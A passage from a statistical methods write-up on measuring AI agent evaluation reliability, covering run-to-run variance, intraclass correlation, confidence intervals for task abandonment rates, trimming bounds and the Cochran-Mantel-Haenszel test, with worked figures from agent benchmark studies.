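$$\hat v=\frac{m}{m-1}\cdot\frac{c}{m}\left(1-\frac{c}{m}\right)=\frac{c(m-c)}{m(m-1)}$$

Three of the five invented runs passed, so the variance estimate is 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.30, compared with 0.24 from the uncorrected formula. The 0.30 is also half the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which was six out of ten. A single run has no pairs, so it can't give an estimate.

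Across a whole benchmark, results vary for two reasons: some tasks are harder than others, and the same agent gets different results on the same task. If $p_i$ is the pass rate on task i and $\bar p$ is the average over tasks, the total variance splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{within tasks}}$$

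The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within them. The ICC is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run and 0 if all tasks have the same pass rate.

Published summary figures are sometimes enough to estimate run-to-run variance. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, passed 34.4% of 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between rounds.

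- The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226.
- The within-task variance is 500 × 0.015², or 0.113.
- The remaining 0.113 lies between tasks, so the ICC is about 0.5.

The 1.5 points are an estimate from ten rounds, and their chi-square interval, taken at face value, allows any ICC from 0 to 0.76. The agent's pass@5 and pass^5 offer a check on the ICC. If pass rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates, an ICC of 0.5 implies a pass@5 of 59% and a pass^5 of 13%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, which fit an ICC of roughly 0.6. The exact method is to count disagreements task by task, which uses all 5,000 results instead of ten averages.

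### More runs or more tasks

The split shows what repeated runs can and can't improve. With n tasks and T runs of each, the standard error of the average score on those particular tasks depends only on the variance within tasks. If the evaluator wants to generalise to new tasks of the same kind, the variance between tasks matters too:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{same tasks}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{new tasks}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}}$$

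The table applies these formulas to DeepSWE-preview, with an ICC of 0.5. The last column shows the error for new tasks if the evaluator had instead used the same number of runs on different tasks, one run each. All errors are in percentage points.

| Runs per task | Total runs | Same 500 tasks | New tasks | New tasks, if each run had its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
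| 2 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Ten runs per task cut the error on this fixed benchmark by two-thirds, but cut the error for new tasks by only a quarter. No number of repeats can bring the error for new tasks below 1.5 points.

Which error to report depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether a new scaffold beats the old one on these 500 tasks needs the smaller error. Anyone who claims that the agent can fix about a third of software bugs needs the larger error, and must also assume that the benchmark's tasks are a fair sample of those bugs.

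*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a language model benchmark as a random draw from a much larger hypothetical set, and the average score as an estimate of performance on that set. If pass rates are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, two runs per question cut the variance of this estimate by a third compared with one run. Four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

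Repeats can still be well worthwhile. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. However, he uses a between-question variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, while his assumptions give 1/12, so the figures should be about 12.9 and 6.8.

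Miller also warns against treating repeated runs of the same question as independent questions. Treating DeepSWE-preview's 5,000 results as if they came from 5,000 tasks gives an error of 0.7 points. That is too large for estimating its score on the same 500 tasks, and less than half the correct error for estimating its score on new ones.

Many evaluations have too few repeats to separate run-to-run error from task-sampling error. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 agents on 107 planning problems such as freight routing and staff scheduling, running one agent three times and the others once. The best agent passed 35.5% of the tasks, with a standard error of about 4.6 points as an estimate of its pass rate on new tasks. We don't know how much its score would change if it tried the same 107 tasks again.

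AgentRoom, by contrast, has dozens of runs on one task but only four tasks. Four tasks give three degrees of freedom, so the true standard deviation between tasks could be anywhere from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, even with unlimited runs of each. Another hundred runs of the ledger task would improve the estimates for that task but not for other back-end services.

### The ICC in agent evaluations

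Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC directly in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA's 165 questions need reasoning and tools such as web search, while FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. To save money, they used a random 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions. A language model, o4-mini, marked the answers, and they counted runs that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong.

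On FRAMES, the ICC of eight model configurations ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, although the paper's abstract gives 0.71 as the maximum. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across the three difficulty levels and two models with web search. The last columns of the table below show how often two runs of the same question would disagree, calculated from the published variances.

| GAIA level | Questions | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Disagreement, GPT-4o | Disagreement, GPT-5 |
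|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 16% | 11% |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 12% | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 9% | 19% |

On the hardest questions, GPT-4o's runs disagree less often than GPT-5's, although Mustahsan and colleagues, who describe an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability, conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. GPT-4o nearly always fails these questions, so its runs agree 91% of the time. Its ICC is low because its pass rates hardly differ between questions, which leaves little variance between tasks relative to the variance within them.

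The ICC depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. Adding a few very easy and very hard tasks would raise it without any change in the agent. Turning off random sampling can raise it too. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gave its more likely answer, its average accuracy would stay at 50% and the ICC would rise from 1/3 to 1. But the variance between questions would triple, and repeats could no longer reduce the error.

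For the same reason, a gain in accuracy from replacing one agent with another can be real even if the ICC does not improve, so Mustahsan and colleagues are mistaken to advise trusting the gain only when the ICC also improves. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search scored 77% with an ICC of 0.50, and GPT-4o with search scored 64% with an ICC of 0.74. Whether that gain is real depends on its standard error. Developers may separately care that GPT-5 was less consistent, with two runs on the same task disagreeing about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend publishing the within-task variance, which measures this consistency better than the ICC does.

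They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because the estimated ICC keeps falling until about those numbers of runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.65 with two runs to 0.56 with 64. They attribute the drop to regression to the mean.

A simpler explanation is a bias in their formula. They estimate the variance between tasks from the variance of the task averages, but averages over a few runs also vary by chance, which adds $\sigma_w^2/T$ to the estimate. Applied to the 64-run value, this bias alone predicts 0.64 with two runs. It reproduces the two-run figures to within about 0.01 in five of the six combinations of model and level. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it predicts a steeper fall than they found.

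Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ from the variance of the task averages removes the bias, and the estimate is then about right on average even with two runs. It will still be noisy. For normal scores, the standard error of an ICC of ρ from n tasks with T runs each is roughly

$$\text{SE}\approx(1-\rho)\,\bigl(1+(T-1)\rho\bigr)\sqrt{\frac{2}{T(T-1)(n-1)}}$$

With 26 questions and an ICC of 0.3, the standard error is 0.11 for four runs per question and 0.06 for 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03. The hardest level of GAIA has too few questions to reach that, even with 64 runs per question.

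For the average score, they too conclude that evaluators should add tasks first and repeat runs only when there are no more tasks to add. A poster by Mustahsan and colleagues repeats this advice. In their example, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than the same number of runs on 10 tasks. The example assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than in any of their own results. If the two variances are equal, as for DeepSWE-preview, the reduction is still 65%. However, measuring the agent's consistency as well requires at least two runs of every task.

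### Intervals for abandonment rates

The usual 95% interval for a rate $\hat p$ observed in n runs is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The normal-approximation interval for a proportion relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many results are approximately normal, so it fails badly for small counts. For example, none of AgentRoom's 17 Sonnet pairs abandoned the ledger task. With $\hat p = 0$, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 17 runs are too few to establish that pairs never quit.

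Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval against alternatives on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 results. They picked 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets of each size from each rate, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for small evaluations. Estimating a single abandonment rate doesn't require the Bayesian models with hidden states that *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* mentions among newer proposals.

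The Wilson interval contains every rate p that the normal approximation wouldn't reject when the standard error uses p itself instead of $\hat p$. With z = 1.96, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, has a 2.5% chance. For zero events in n runs, the limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$, so

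$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.025^{1/n}$$

The table applies both to AgentRoom's counts on the ledger task.

| Arm and model | Abandoned | Wilson 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRoom, Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 to 43% | 0 to 52% |
| AgentRoom, Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 17 | 0 to 18% | 0 to 20% |
| AgentRoom, Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 17 | 1 to 27% | 0.1 to 29% |
| AgentRoom, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 21 | 3 to 29% | 1 to 30% |
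| Solo, Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 33 | 9 to 34% | 7 to 35% |
| Solo, Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 35 | 21 to 51% | 19 to 52% |

Zero abandonments in 17 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as nearly 20%, slightly more than the 18% that Cho and Lee's script found for Sonnet working alone. Zero in five runs is consistent with a rate as high as about 52%. If the Gemini pairs abandoned half their runs, about one in 32 sets of five runs would still contain no abandonments.

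The exact interval is the safer choice for a claim that an agent rarely quits, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide, and on average it is, but their simulation draws true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few of them are close to zero, where abandonment rates often lie. Suppose an agent abandons 1% of its runs and the evaluator makes 17. There is about a 16% chance of at least one abandonment, in which case the Wilson interval starts above 1% and excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval therefore contains the true rate only 84% of the time in this example.

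Showing that an abandonment rate is low takes many runs. If no runs are abandoned, the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval falls below 10% after 36 runs, below 5% after 72 and below 1% after 368. If even one run is abandoned, reaching each of these limits takes more runs.

Like the sample-size formulas, these intervals assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of abandonment. That may be roughly true of one model on one task. An interval for the three models' combined AgentRoom runs would describe only that mix of models.

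## How does abandonment affect the variance and the average score?

Abandoned runs usually score much lower than finished ones, so they widen the spread of an agent's scores and lower the average. AgentRoom's two main claims, fewer abandoned runs and less variation between runs, could be two measurements of the same result.

### Two groups of runs in one variance

Suppose an agent abandons a share $q$ of its runs, and the scores of those runs have average $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$. All its other runs count as completed, even if the work was poor, and their scores have average $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The gap between the two averages is $\Delta=\mu_c-\mu_a$.

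The overall average is $\mu_c-q\Delta$. The completed runs' average lies $q\Delta$ above it, and the abandoned runs' average lies $(1-q)\Delta$ below it. Any score's distance from the overall average is its distance from its own group's average plus that group's distance from the overall average. Squaring these distances and averaging over all runs gives the variance. The cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero. The distances between the averages contribute

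$$q(1-q)^2\Delta^2+(1-q)q^2\Delta^2=q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

so the total variance is

$$\sigma^2=q\,\sigma_a^2+(1-q)\,\sigma_c^2+q(1-q)\,\Delta^2$$

In the earlier example, every finished run scored 0.8 and every abandoned run scored 0.1. Scores did not vary within either group, so all the variance came from the last term.

Real scores also vary within each group. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.15 within both groups and a gap of 0.4 between their average scores.

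| Abandonment rate | q(1 − q) | Variance added by the gap | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Abandonment adds the most variance when the agent abandons half its runs. An agent that improves from abandoning 90% of its runs to abandoning 50% therefore becomes less consistent. Variance rises fastest when abandonment is rare, so going from 0 to 10% adds nine times as much variance as going from 40 to 50%.

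### Whether AgentRoom found one effect or two

On the ledger task, T4, lone Sonnet 4.6 agents abandoned 6 of 33 runs, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.222, or a variance of 0.049. Cho and Lee don't give the average score of the abandoned runs, so the gap between that average and the average of the other runs has to be assumed. If the gap is 0.4, abandonment contributes (6/33) × (27/33) × 0.4², or 0.024, about half the variance. Without that contribution, the standard deviation would be 0.16, close to the 0.14 for pairs, which abandoned none of their runs.

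The result depends heavily on the assumed gap:

| Assumed gap | Share of Solo variance due to abandonment | Standard deviation without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.11 |

Two smaller sets of runs suggest that a gap of 0.4 is possible but not a cautious assumption. In the ChatDev-style pipeline, four of the six runs that didn't crash left a one-file skeleton. The six scores had a standard deviation of 0.197, and a gap much above 0.4 would have produced a larger standard deviation. Among the five Gemini agents that worked alone, two of which abandoned the task, the standard deviation of 0.266 allows a gap of up to about 0.5. Both gap figures are upper limits and come from different agents.

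The 0.16 is also an average over both groups. If all six stubs had the same score, the completed runs alone would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Both values are well within the margin of error for the pairs' 0.14, which comes from only 14 runs.

Applying the same gap of 0.4 to all three models, in both arms, gives these standard deviations:

| Model, on T4 | Solo, reported | Solo, without the gap | AgentRoom, reported | AgentRoom, without the gap |
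|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For Sonnet and Haiku, most of the difference between the arms disappears. The reduction in standard deviation shrinks from 37% to 12% with Sonnet, and from 32% to 13% with Haiku.

GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern, since its pairs still vary about half as much as its lone agents. That result depends on two pairs that count as abandoned under the codebook even though they used their full time. If those two pairs scored about as well as the others, the pairs' standard deviation stays at 0.15 and the reduction is under 20%.

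Results were similar on T5, the trading platform task. Sonnet's standard deviation was 0.23 for lone agents and 0.13 for pairs. Across the three models, lone agents abandoned 23% of their runs on this task and pairs abandoned none. If Sonnet's own rate was 23% and the gap in average score between completed and abandoned runs was again 0.4, removing the variance due to abandonment would lower its lone-agent standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.16.

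Abandonment also lowers the average score, by q times the gap. With a gap of 0.4, it accounts for much of AgentRoom's lead in quality on T4:

| Model, on T4 | Solo average | AgentRoom average | Lead | Part of the lead due to abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.544 | 0.669 | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.530 | 0.662 | 0.132 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.145 | 0.174 |

For GPT-5.4, the calculated effect of abandonment is larger than the pairs' entire lead, which would mean that lone agents did slightly better than pairs when they completed the task. These figures are the least reliable because the quality comparison includes only 12 of GPT-5.4's 17 Solo runs, and the abandonment rate among those 12 could differ from the rate across all 17.

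Lower abandonment, lower variance and higher average quality may therefore be mostly one effect, though it would still be a useful one. A developer who reads them as independent claims will expect pairs to produce steadier work even with a model that never quits, and the published figures don't support that.

### The phrase "non-failing runs"

Cho and Lee say that the reduction in standard deviation holds among "in-budget non-failing runs". Their counts suggest that this group includes abandoned runs, so abandonment could still explain the reduction.

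The quality comparison seems to include abandoned runs. It has 32 lone Sonnet runs, but only 27 of the 33 in the abandonment count were not abandoned. If the 32 all come from those 33, they include at least five of the six abandoned runs. For Haiku, the comparison includes all 35 lone runs, 12 of which were abandoned. For GPT-5.4, only eight of the 17 lone runs were not abandoned, so at least four of the 12 runs with scores were abandoned. The caption to the chart of score distributions also says that its runs are those of the abandonment analysis. "Non-failing" therefore probably means that a run had no infrastructure failure.

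A table with one row per run would show how much of the variance comes from abandonment. It would need columns for the model, the arm, the judge's score, the abandonment label and how each agent's session ended. Readers could then measure the gap and calculate the standard deviation of the completed runs in each arm. But with 27 lone Sonnet runs and 17 pairs, one standard deviation would have to be about 1.6 times the other for the difference to be significant under an F test. A difference between 0.16 and 0.14 would be far too small to detect, so the runs from all three models would have to be combined.

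### What to do with abandoned runs

An evaluator comparing the quality of two arms can score abandoned runs as they stand, report the abandonment rate and the average of the completed runs separately, or drop the abandoned runs and compare the rest.

If abandoned runs are dropped, the completed runs in the two arms may not be comparable, even though this seems to compare finished work with finished work. Suppose each arm has ten runs, of which six start well and four start badly, for instance with a poor choice of database. Lone agents quit after a bad start, while pairs keep going and produce mediocre work.

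| | Lone agents | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Six runs with a good start | 0.8 each | 0.8 each |
| Four runs with a bad start | Abandoned, 0.1 each | Completed, 0.5 each |
| Average of all runs | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Average without abandoned runs | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Standard deviation of all runs | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation without abandoned runs | 0 | 0.15 |

The pairs did at least as well as the lone agents from every starting point, but they look worse and less consistent once the evaluator drops the abandoned runs. The lone agents quit after bad starts, so the remaining data include bad starts only for the pairs. If the lone agents had quit at random, dropping those runs would not have biased the averages. The evaluator usually can't tell whether agents quit at random, because she never sees how an abandoned run would have turned out.

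This problem also affects the standard deviations. Even with a full table of runs, a lower or equal spread among the pairs' completed runs would not establish whether pairs work more steadily.

Clinical trials have the same difficulty when patients stop taking a drug or die before the final measurement. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the US medicines regulator's edition of international guidance, calls these "intercurrent events". They happen after treatment begins, and they affect either what a measurement means or whether it exists. The guidance asks researchers to decide before the trial how each kind of event enters the question they want to answer. It describes five strategies, which carry over to agents as follows:

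| Strategy | What it means for an abandoned run |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Score whatever the agent left behind |
| Composite | Count quitting as part of the outcome, for example as a score of 0 |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the score if the agent had not quit |
| While on treatment | Judge only the work done before the agent quit |
| Principal stratum | Compare only runs that agents would complete in either arm |

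When an agent quits early, the best default is to score the files as it left them. This keeps every run in the analysis, and those files are what the user receives. Unfinished files can always be scored, whereas a clinical trial can't measure the later blood pressure of a patient who has died.

The drawback is that a scorer may give a useless stub some credit for tidy code. An evaluator who thinks a stub is worth nothing can use the composite strategy. *The estimands framework*, a primer on the guidance, explains that this strategy assigns a set outcome value to everyone who experiences the event. If the gap for Sonnet is 0.4, the six abandoned runs average about 0.22, and changing their scores to 0 would raise AgentRoom's lead from 0.125 to about 0.16.

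The FDA points out a weakness of the hypothetical strategy for patients who can't tolerate a drug, which is that the answer depends on why they would have continued taking it. An evaluator could have the scaffold tell a quitting agent to continue, but the result would apply to an agent with a different scaffold.

Reporting the abandonment rate and the completed runs' average separately gives readers more detail than one overall average. In the invented example, lone agents abandon 40% of runs and average 0.80 on the rest, while pairs abandon none and average 0.68. These figures describe each arm correctly, but the 0.12 difference between the averages does not estimate how a partner affects quality. The FDA warns that comparing subsets of patients based on what actually happened to them mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients. It also considers an average among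 survivors alone an inappropriate summary of a treatment that saves lives.

If a run ends because of an infrastructure failure, however, its score should be treated as missing data. A run that stops when the model service goes down after 40 seconds contains no information about the agent's work, so the evaluator can repeat it. Repeating runs is valid only if the fault is unrelated to the experimental arm. GPT-5.4-mini crashed when agents used AgentRoom's coordination tools at the same time, and Cho and Lee excluded the model because the fault was in OpenAI's program. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of coordination, but a developer who wants to run pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents would count those crashes against AgentRoom.

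Missing scores can matter as much as dropped runs. The quality comparison for Sonnet includes 32 of the 33 Solo runs but only 14 of the 17 AgentRoom runs. If the three missing AgentRoom runs had scored 0, the AgentRoom average would be 0.55, almost the same as Solo's, but they probably scored much higher. Cho and Lee say that some runs finished too late to be included and that their results agree in direction with the others. They also report a standard deviation of 0.14 for the larger pool. If that pool includes all 17 AgentRoom runs, three zeros would have raised the standard deviation to about 0.29.

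### Trimming bounds

An evaluator may want to know whether pairs do better work on runs that a lone agent would also complete. She can calculate limits on the difference, but not its exact value. The economist Lee (2009), not the Lee of AgentRoom, developed the method in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people. Random assignment decided who could enrol, but wages exist only for people who have jobs, and the program also changed who had a job.

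The method compares people who would have a job whether or not they could enrol. For agents, the equivalent is runs that would be completed in either arm. With Sonnet on T4, it works like this:

1. Calculate the completion rates. Lone agents completed 27 of 33 runs, or 82%, and pairs completed 17 of 17, or 100%.
2. Divide the difference by the higher rate: (1 − 0.82) / 1 = 0.18. About 18% of the pairs' completed runs are extra ones that a lone agent would have abandoned.
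3. Convert this to runs. 18% of 17 is about three.
4. Suppose the three extra runs were the pairs' best. Remove the three highest scores, average the other 14, and subtract the average of the 27 completed Solo runs. This is the lower limit of the pairs' advantage.
5. Suppose instead that they were the pairs' worst. Remove the three lowest scores and repeat the subtraction. This is the upper limit.

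Nobody can identify the three extra runs, but no choice of three could push the difference outside these limits.

The calculation needs individual scores. As an illustration, suppose the pairs' scores are normally distributed with the reported average of 0.669 and standard deviation of 0.14. Suppose also that the completed Solo runs average 0.617, which follows from a gap of 0.4. Trimming moves the pairs' average to 0.62 or 0.71, so their advantage is between about 0.01 and 0.10. Each limit has a standard error of about 0.05, so even if all these assumptions are right, the data are consistent with no advantage on runs that a lone agent would also complete.

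The limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that the arms are comparable before the runs start. Random assignment ensures this in a trial, and alternating the arms helps to ensure it here. The second, called monotonicity, is that the treatment changes completion in only one direction. Adding a partner may help complete a run that a lone agent would have abandoned, but it must never cause a pair to abandon a run that a lone agent would have completed.

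Monotonicity would hold automatically if Sonnet pairs never abandoned the task, but 17 runs without an abandonment aren't enough to establish that they never do. Monotonicity could fail if each agent in a pair sometimes leaves work to the other and both then stop. Lee notes that the assumption can't be tested with data on outcomes and completion alone. He also describes wider bounds by Zhang and Rubin that don't need the assumption, as long as the two completion rates add up to more than 100%. For Haiku, which completed 23 of 35 Solo runs and 16 of 17 AgentRoom runs, those bounds would trim up to 36% of the pairs' completed runs and 9% of the lone agents'.

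Trimming is most useful when the completion rates are close. In the Job Corps study, 61% of those offered training and 57% of the others had a job after four years, so Lee trimmed 6.8% and put the effect on wages between roughly −2% and +10%. Filling in the missing wages with the highest and lowest plausible values gave limits about 14 times as far apart on the logarithmic scale he used. In AgentRoom, the trimmed share is 30% for Haiku and 48% for GPT-5.4. If scores were normally distributed, the limits for GPT-5.4 would be about 0.23 apart, which is more than its lead of 0.145.

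With so few runs, the estimate of the trimmed share is poor. Lee warns that intervals around the limits may be inaccurate when samples are small and the true share is close to zero, and he recommends also reporting the difference without trimming. A cautious evaluator can report a range wide enough to cover the intervals for both the limits and the untrimmed difference.

Information known before the runs start can narrow the limits. If a benchmark has many tasks, the evaluator can trim within each task and then average the results, weighting each task by its number of completed runs in the untrimmed arm. This keeps her from removing all the hard tasks to get one limit and all the easy ones to get the other. She can't group runs by the number of files or messages, because the arm affects those numbers.

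## How does the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test pool results across models and tasks?

The simplest way to combine results from several models and tasks is to add up all the runs in each arm. This can give the wrong answer, as in this invented example:

| | Lone agents, abandoned | Pairs, abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 8 of 40 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Hard task | 6 of 10 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
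| Both tasks added up | 14 of 50 (28%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Pairs abandon less often on each task but more often overall, because 40 of their 50 runs were on the hard task. This is Simpson's reversal, which can occur when there is a confounder, a variable such as task difficulty that affects the outcome and also differs between the arms.

The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test compares the arms only within each stratum, here one model on one task, and then combines the comparisons. In the example, the combined estimate is that the odds of abandonment are 1.7 times as high for lone agents as for pairs. Calculating the same odds ratio from the totals gives 0.54, which wrongly suggests that lone agents abandon less often.

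The method comes from medicine. Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, compared the smoking habits of women with and without certain lung cancers. With all the women in one table, the odds ratio for smoking more than a pack a day versus never smoking was 7.1. After they divided the women into 12 groups by age and occupation, the odds ratio was 10.7.

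### Expected abandonments in one stratum

For each stratum, the evaluator fills in a two-by-two table:

| | Abandoned | Not abandoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | a | b | n₁ |
| AgentRoom | c | d | n₂ |
| Total | m | N − m | N |

For Sonnet 4.6 on the ledger task, T4, a is 6, b is 27, c is 0 and d is 17.

The test asks how surprising these numbers would be if the arm made no difference. In that case, the m abandonments would fall at random among the N runs. Imagine a shuffled pack of N cards, m of them marked, from which Solo receives n₁ cards and AgentRoom the rest. The number of marked cards in Solo's hand follows the hypergeometric distribution:

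$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{n_1}{a}\binom{n_2}{m-a}}{\binom{N}{m}}$$

Each card in Solo's hand has a chance of m/N of being marked, so the expected number is

$$E=\frac{n_1 m}{N}$$

If the cards were independent of each other, the variance would be that of a binomial count, $n_1\frac{m}{N}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)$. But each marked card in the hand leaves one fewer for the remaining places, and this shrinks the variance by a factor of $n_2/(N-1)$. Multiplying the two gives

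$$V=\frac{n_1 n_2\, m\,(N-m)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

Sonnet abandoned 6 of its 50 runs, and 33 of the 50 were Solo runs. By chance alone, the Solo arm would have 3.96 abandonments on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1. All six abandonments were in the Solo arm, which would happen by chance 7% of the time.

Fisher's exact test uses the same distribution, so the 7% is also the one-sided p-value of 0.070 that Cho and Lee report for Sonnet. Their values for the other models are 0.025 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.005 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet's result is inconclusive by itself, but it is in the same direction as the others and should count as some evidence.

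### Adding up the strata

The CMH test adds up the differences between observed and expected counts, squares the total and divides by the sum of the variances:

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum a-\sum E\right)^2}{\sum V}$$

If the arm makes no difference in any stratum, this statistic roughly follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Small differences in the same direction add up across strata, while differences in opposite directions cancel out.

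Mantel and Haenszel also subtract a half from the size of the total difference before squaring it:

$$\chi^2_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\left(\left|\sum a-\sum E\right|-\tfrac12\right)^2}{\sum V}$$

This continuity correction accounts for counts changing in whole steps while the chi-square distribution is continuous. It makes the test more conservative unless the difference is very small.

Cochran's name comes first because he had proposed a similar test five years earlier, in *Some Methods for Strengthening the Common χ² Tests* (1954). Radhakrishna (1965), in *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables*, describes it as a weighted average of the differences between two treatments. The two approaches are closely related, because

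$$a-\frac{n_1m}{N}=\frac{ad-bc}{N}=\frac{n_1n_2}{N}\left(\frac{a}{n_1}-\frac{c}{n_2}\right)$$

The excess of abandonments in the Solo arm is therefore the difference between the two abandonment rates, multiplied by a weight of $n_1n_2/N$.

In their textbook on cancer studies, Breslow and Day credit the test to both papers and the exact variance to Mantel and Haenszel. The exact variance has N − 1 in the denominator where the usual chi-square formula effectively has N. The difference hardly matters with 50 runs in a stratum, but if each stratum has only one run per arm, the usual formula gives half the exact variance.

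The weight $n_1n_2/N$ is also useful for planning, since Mantel and Haenszel treat it as the amount of information in a stratum. Sonnet's 33 Solo and 17 AgentRoom runs give a weight of 11.2. Ten times as many Solo runs would raise it only to 16.2, and it would stay below 17 however many were added, so adding runs to the smaller arm usually helps more. A stratum with runs in only one arm has a weight of zero. For fixed totals, the information is greatest when the ratio of Solo to AgentRoom runs is the same in every stratum, which also rules out a reversal like the one in the first example.

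### The common odds ratio

The test shows whether the arms differ but not by how much. For the size of the difference, Mantel and Haenszel proposed a single odds ratio for all strata:

$$\text{OR}_{MH}=\frac{\sum ad/N}{\sum bc/N}$$

The odds ratio in one stratum is ad/bc, and this formula is a weighted average of those ratios with weights of bc/N. According to Breslow and Day, the weights roughly match the precision of each stratum's odds ratio when the true ratio is near 1. The formula also gives a usable answer when a stratum has a zero in one cell, because it sums across strata before dividing. Sonnet's odds ratio is infinite because none of its pairs abandoned the task, but in the pooled formula its stratum adds 2.04 to the numerator and nothing to the denominator.

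The numerator of the odds ratio minus its denominator equals the total excess of abandonments in the Solo arm over the number expected. The odds ratio is therefore above 1 when lone agents abandoned more runs than expected and below 1 when they abandoned fewer, so the effect it shows is always in the same direction as the test result.

Calling the result a "common" odds ratio assumes that the true ratio is the same in every stratum. The test itself doesn't need this assumption (Silcocks, *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator*). Mantel and Haenszel thought a constant ratio was usually unrealistic and presented their formula as an average, which may hide large differences between strata. They recommended also looking at the individual strata, especially the larger ones.

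### The interval

The estimate lacked a good general variance formula until Robins, Breslow and Greenland published one in 1986. Silcocks derives it in four steps:

1. For a single table, the variance of the logarithm of the odds ratio is about 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d.
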